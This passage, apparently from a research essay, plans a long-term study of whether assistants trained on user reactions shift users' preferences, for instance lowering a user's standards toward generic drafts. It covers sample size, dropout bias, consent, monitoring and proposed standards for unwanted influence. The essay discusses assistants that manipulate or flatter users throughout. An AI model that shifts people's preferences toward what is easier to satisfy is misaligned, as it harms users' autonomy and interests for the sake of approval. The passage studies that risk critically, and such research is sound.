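| Recruits per group, ending at month 6 | 875 | 3,160 |
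| Recruits per group, ending at month 7 | 985 | 3,550 |
| Recruits for all three groups, ending at month 7 | 2,950 | 10,650 |

Planning for an effect of 0.10 would be safer. Ibrahim and colleagues picked topics on which affirmation could do the most harm and measured its effect while people were still using the assistant. Part of any effect will probably fade during the common period. If half of the 0.19 faded, detecting the rest would take about 1,740 people per group.

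To convert effect sizes to percentage points, suppose each person judges 20 pairs, and people's underlying rates of picking the agreeable reply average 50%, with a standard deviation of 15 points. Chance in the 20 choices raises the standard deviation of the observed rates to about 18 points, so an effect of 0.19 standard deviations is 3.5 points and an effect of 0.10 is 1.8. Detecting the 2 points left over in the earlier 12-point example would take about 1,330 people per group.

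The researchers can reduce these numbers by adjusting for each person's choices at month 0. This multiplies the number needed by 1 − r², where r is the correlation between first and last choices, so an r of 0.6 would reduce it by 36%. But comparing all three groups with one another requires three tests, and each could produce a false positive by chance. Dividing the significance level by three to allow for this raises the number needed by about a third. With both changes and an r of 0.6, the number needed is about 15% lower than the original.

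The assumption about dropout is rougher than the rest of the calculation. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) describes a survey of 1,182 users of Character.AI, a companion app. About a year later, 37% of them answered a second survey. At a steady rate of loss, 61% would have remained after six months, which is more than half, but these people had only two surveys to complete. Less work doesn't guarantee better retention, though. When Kirk and colleagues gave a separate group one session and then nothing for a month, 86.5% came back, slightly fewer than finished the month of daily chats.

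### When different people leave each group

Suppose half of the users in each group pick the agreeable reply 40% of the time and the other half pick it 60% of the time. Each group then loses half its members. The neutral assistant loses both kinds of user at the same rate, but the tuned assistant loses 60% of the users who pick the agreeable reply less often and 40% of the others. Its remaining users now pick the agreeable reply 52% of the time, compared with 50% in the neutral group, although nobody's preferences have changed and dropout was equal.

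The first test would detect this problem, because the people who stayed with the tuned assistant would already have been at 52% at month 0. But it could not detect dropout that depends on later changes in people's preferences.

Unequal workloads can also cause unequal dropout. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, 15.7% of people with an assistant did not complete all their sessions, while 10% of those without one did not complete both their surveys. The researchers report no significant difference in dropout, but their test statistic and p-value fit a comparison of the three assistant groups alone. If the four groups were equally large, a gap that size between people with and without an assistant would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. A six-month study should give every group the same tests, on the same dates, for the same pay.

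Small design choices may keep more people in the study. Kirk and colleagues let participants miss one session a week, and Ibrahim and colleagues spread a $10 completion bonus over the three weeks of their study. People who stop using their assistant should still take the tests. The main analysis in *Living with AI Companions* included 108 people who had stopped using chatbots, with their use recorded as zero.

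Some people will still drop out, and the researchers can't ignore them. If half of the tuned group is missing and the rest pick the agreeable reply 52% of the time, the rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 26% to 76%. The researchers could narrow this range by choosing 100 of the missing people at random and paying them enough that nearly all return. If those people pick the agreeable reply 48% of the time, the best estimate for the whole group is 50%, which removes the false shift.

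*Living with AI Companions* used a Heckman correction, which models which participants return and adjusts the results for hidden causes that affect both returning and the outcome. The correction works best when some factor affects whether people return but not their preferences. Researchers could create such a factor by randomly varying how much money they offer participants to take the last test.

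### Consent, monitoring and stopping

Asking users for consent is worth some loss of precision. A developer could run much of this study without consent, since companies routinely test versions of a product on their users, and the sample would be more representative. But the company would then be spending six months testing, without users' knowledge, whether it could change what they want.

Participants don't need to know which assistant they have. Researchers could tell them at the start that the assistants differ in manner, that one might influence what participants want, and that they will get a full explanation at the end. In *MEM-STRESS* (2026), a field study of a chatbot for stress, researchers told participants that the chatbot was an AI research system, could respond inappropriately, and gave no professional advice.

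Six months is also long enough for people to change their minds about what they share. *Long-term Measurements* recommends "dynamic consent", which lets participants revise their permissions during the study. Joan might share all her chats in January and withdraw those about her sister in May. The researchers would lose part of her log but could still use her judgements of the test pairs.

Kirk and colleagues gave participants a "Report Harm" button that ended the session and alerted the researchers. Participants used it only for technical problems. Such a button is necessary but unlikely to catch a preference shift, because a person whose standards have fallen may be delighted with the assistant. The assistants also need instructions for emergencies. *MEM-STRESS* instructed its assistants to stop ordinary coaching and direct users to help if they mentioned self-harm, abuse or a medical emergency.

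Monitoring participants for signs of trouble can conflict with protecting their privacy. *Long-term Measurements* suggests local differential privacy, which adds random noise to each person's data before it leaves their device. The noise protects participants' privacy, but it also prevents anyone from noticing when a participant is in trouble. Software on the participant's own device could check for warning signs and offer help directly, without sending their words to the researchers.

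An independent board should review the results at months 1 and 3 and be able to stop the study. The board should stop it for harm, such as worsening depression or withdrawal from friends, but not merely because preferences have shifted, since the study would then end before anyone learned whether the shift lasts.

The board can't rely on statistical significance alone, so it should decide in advance how large an apparent increase in harm it will tolerate, even if chance could explain the increase. Kirk and colleagues estimated that one extra person in every 23 would come to want a warm assistant more while liking it less. If the tuned assistant had the same effect, about 38 of its 875 recruits would be affected. But with about 617 people left in each group at month 3, an effect of that size would produce a statistically significant result only about 40% of the time.

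Testing for a shift in preferences at the 5% level at months 1, 3 and 6 could raise the chance of at least one false positive to as much as 14%. The researchers should either treat month 6 as the main test or require much stronger evidence at the earlier dates.

### What each result would mean

By month 7, the researchers would have satisfaction ratings, choices with and without the facts, and choices after the common period.

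| Result | Most likely conclusion |
| --- | --- |
| Satisfaction rises, but choices between stored replies don't change | No sign of a preference shift. The assistant improved, people learned to use it, or they rated more generously. |
| Choices change more with the tuned assistant, but the facts reverse the difference | The tuned assistant changed what people believed about the replies. |
| The difference survives the facts but disappears in the common period | A short-lived preference shift, or a reaction to the current assistant |
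| The difference survives both | A lasting preference shift. If it is towards cheaper replies, it supports the easier-to-please hypothesis. |
| Choices change equally with both assistants, but not in the third group | Using an assistant has an effect, but training on reactions adds nothing detectable. |
| Choices change equally in all three groups | Natural drift, or practice with the test |

The last row assumes that the third group used AI less. If its members secretly kept using their assistants, equal changes could also come from the assistants.

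A finding of no difference is informative only if the study is large enough. In the example with 20 pairs per person, 435 people per group would give a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.4 points, so a result of exactly zero could not rule out a 2-point shift. With 1,570 per group, the interval would be ±1.3 points, and the same result would rule it out. The researchers should also compare how widely individual changes vary in each group, in case opposite shifts cancel out in the average.

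The fourth row is a judgement about the best explanation rather than a proof, because users may have learned things the researchers don't know.

### When is a confirmed shift unwanted?

Suppose the study confirms two shifts. Ravi, 15, used the assistant as a tutor to get through a history exam and now reads history for pleasure. Joan used to reject menu descriptions that could have come from any caterer. She can still tell which draft is more distinctive, but she now prefers the generic one.

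Most people would welcome the first change and regret the second. But the same equations could describe both, as with the personal trainer and the conspiracy theories in the Dynamic Reward model, so we can't explain the difference from the numbers alone. Researchers have proposed several standards that might explain it.

| Standard | Ravi's tutor | Joan's assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Closeness to natural drift | Fails | Fails |
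| Endorsement beforehand | Fails, unless he hoped for the change | Fails |
| Endorsement afterwards | Passes | Passes |
| Preferences about one's own preferences | Passes if he wished he liked history | Fails if she wants to stay demanding |
| A cap on total influence | Depends on the size of the change | Depends on the size of the change |
| Approval by every version of the user | Fails if the old Ravi would rather have no tutor | Passes if the old Joan would rather have generic drafts than none |

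In their 2022 work on recommendation feeds, Carroll and colleagues proposed listing some "safe" preference shifts, including natural drift, and flagging shifts that are far from them. They measure distance as how much more people value what they get than they would have if their preferences had drifted naturally. Suppose Ravi values his history lessons at 8 but would have valued them at 2 under natural drift, while Joan values generic drafts at 7 but would have valued them at 3. The distance is 6 for Ravi and 4 for Joan, so Ravi's tutor looks worse by this measure.

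The main problem with the standard is that natural drift is not necessarily good. Without the tutor, Ravi would have stayed bored. If Joan's standards would have fallen anyway because she was overworked, an assistant that lowered them by the same amount would pass. The 2022 paper acknowledges that the method will penalise harmless systems, and presents a large distance as a reason to investigate.

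In 2024, Carroll and colleagues considered two ways of building natural drift into training. The first scores the system by the preferences people would have had without it. This still allows harmful influence. The would-be poet would naturally have wanted to be a poet, so a system would be rewarded for making him one even if it made him miserable. The second scores the system by people's current preferences but forbids it to alter their natural drift. In most of the paper's examples, the best policy under that rule is to do nothing. The paper's model includes beliefs in a person's "cognitive state", so the rule would also prevent a tutor from teaching much.

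**Endorsement before and after.** Researchers could describe the change to users at month 0 and ask whether they would welcome it, then ask again at the end. Kanwal and Tran include a version of the second question, "reflective endorsement," among their conditions for acceptable influence. It requires that people's dissatisfaction with what happened, judged by their final preferences, stay below a set limit.

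Asking for approval afterward has the same weakness as training on final evaluations. Joan is happy with generic menus, so she endorses the change. In addition to this condition, Kanwal and Tran limit the amount of influence and forbid the system to increase factual errors that affect people's preferences. Asking beforehand avoids the problem, but people can't know what it is like to have an interest they have never had. Ravi might have rejected the change that led him to love history, because he found the subject dull at the time. Requiring approval both before and after would protect Joan but would also prevent many changes like Ravi's.

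Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that telling welcome shifts from unwelcome ones requires knowing people's meta-preferences (their preferences about their own preferences) as well as what caused the shifts. One of the pair dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, so he would welcome a system that gave him the taste. Someone else may enjoy a film but wish they didn't.

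People also care how a change comes about. Joan might be glad to become less fussy through experience but object if a company trained her to be that way. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system should predict how its recommendations will change people and ask for their consent first. A six-month study could supply the prediction. For example, it might show that people who use this assistant choose generic drafts 4 points more often.

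This standard gives the intuitive answer in both cases if Ravi wished he liked history and Joan wanted to stay demanding. Many people will have no such wishes, or only faint ones, and Franklin and colleagues warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. Ashton and Franklin themselves raise the deeper objection that a system could change the meta-preferences first. They expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary preferences, but don't know how easily a system could shift them. The study could find out by asking all three groups at each date what they would like to want.

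**A cap on total influence.** Kanwal and Tran's "bounded influence" sets two limits on Δ(t), their measure of preference shift:

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every t

where B is a total budget and δ is a maximum at any one time. Suppose Joan's preferences shift by 1 point a month for six months. The sum is 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6, or 21. If they had shifted by 6 points in the first month and stayed there, it would be 36. The sum keeps growing even when preferences have stopped changing, so any lasting shift will eventually exceed a fixed budget if the study goes on long enough.

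Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control the speed of change, but as written it controls the size of the change, so a sudden jump to just below δ passes. To limit speed, it would have to cap the increase in Δ from one date to the next.

A cap also ignores the direction of a shift, so if both shifts are 6 points, it treats Ravi's new interest and Joan's lower standards alike. Using a human tutor as the baseline, which Kanwal and Tran suggest for education, would help in judging Ravi's case, since a good teacher might have interested him just as much. But someone then has to decide which baseline suits each case, and that decision largely determines which shifts are judged ethically acceptable.

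**Approval by every version of the user.** The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues calls a policy unambiguously desirable if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ

EU_θ(π) is the total score that the user in condition θ would expect to give policy π, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. The original user and every version of the user that the system could bring about must expect to score the system's policy at least as high as π_noop.

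The scores below are invented. Each policy gets one score from the person's original preferences and one from the changed ones.

| Policy | Original preferences | Changed preferences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ravi: no tutor | 0 | 0 |
| Ravi: tutor who awakens an interest | −1 | 8 |
| Ravi: tutor who only drills exam answers | 2 | 1 |
| Joan: no assistant | 0 | 0 |
| Joan: assistant that keeps her demanding | 6 | 3 |
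| Joan: assistant that lowers her standards | 2 | 7 |

The tutor who awakens an interest in Ravi fails the standard because the bored Ravi would rather have been left alone, while the tutor who drills exam answers passes. Carroll and colleagues consider this caution the standard's main weakness, since doing nothing may be the only policy that passes in many situations. The more versions of a person the researchers count, the more likely one of them is to object.

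Joan's case shows that the standard can also be too permissive. Both of her assistants pass because even a generic draft saves her an evening's work. Carroll and colleagues add a second requirement, which excludes a policy if another acceptable one is at least as good for every version of the user and better for at least one. This excludes neither assistant, because the demanding Joan prefers the first and the changed Joan prefers the second. A useful product can therefore lower its users' standards and still be acceptable to every version of them when the alternative is no product.

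Researchers should choose a standard for judging the result before they see it, and record at month 0 which preferences each participant would like to have. Otherwise, a developer whose users had become easier to please could defend the change by citing those users' endorsement of it afterwards. But the more successfully an assistant has influenced its users, the more likely they are to endorse the change.
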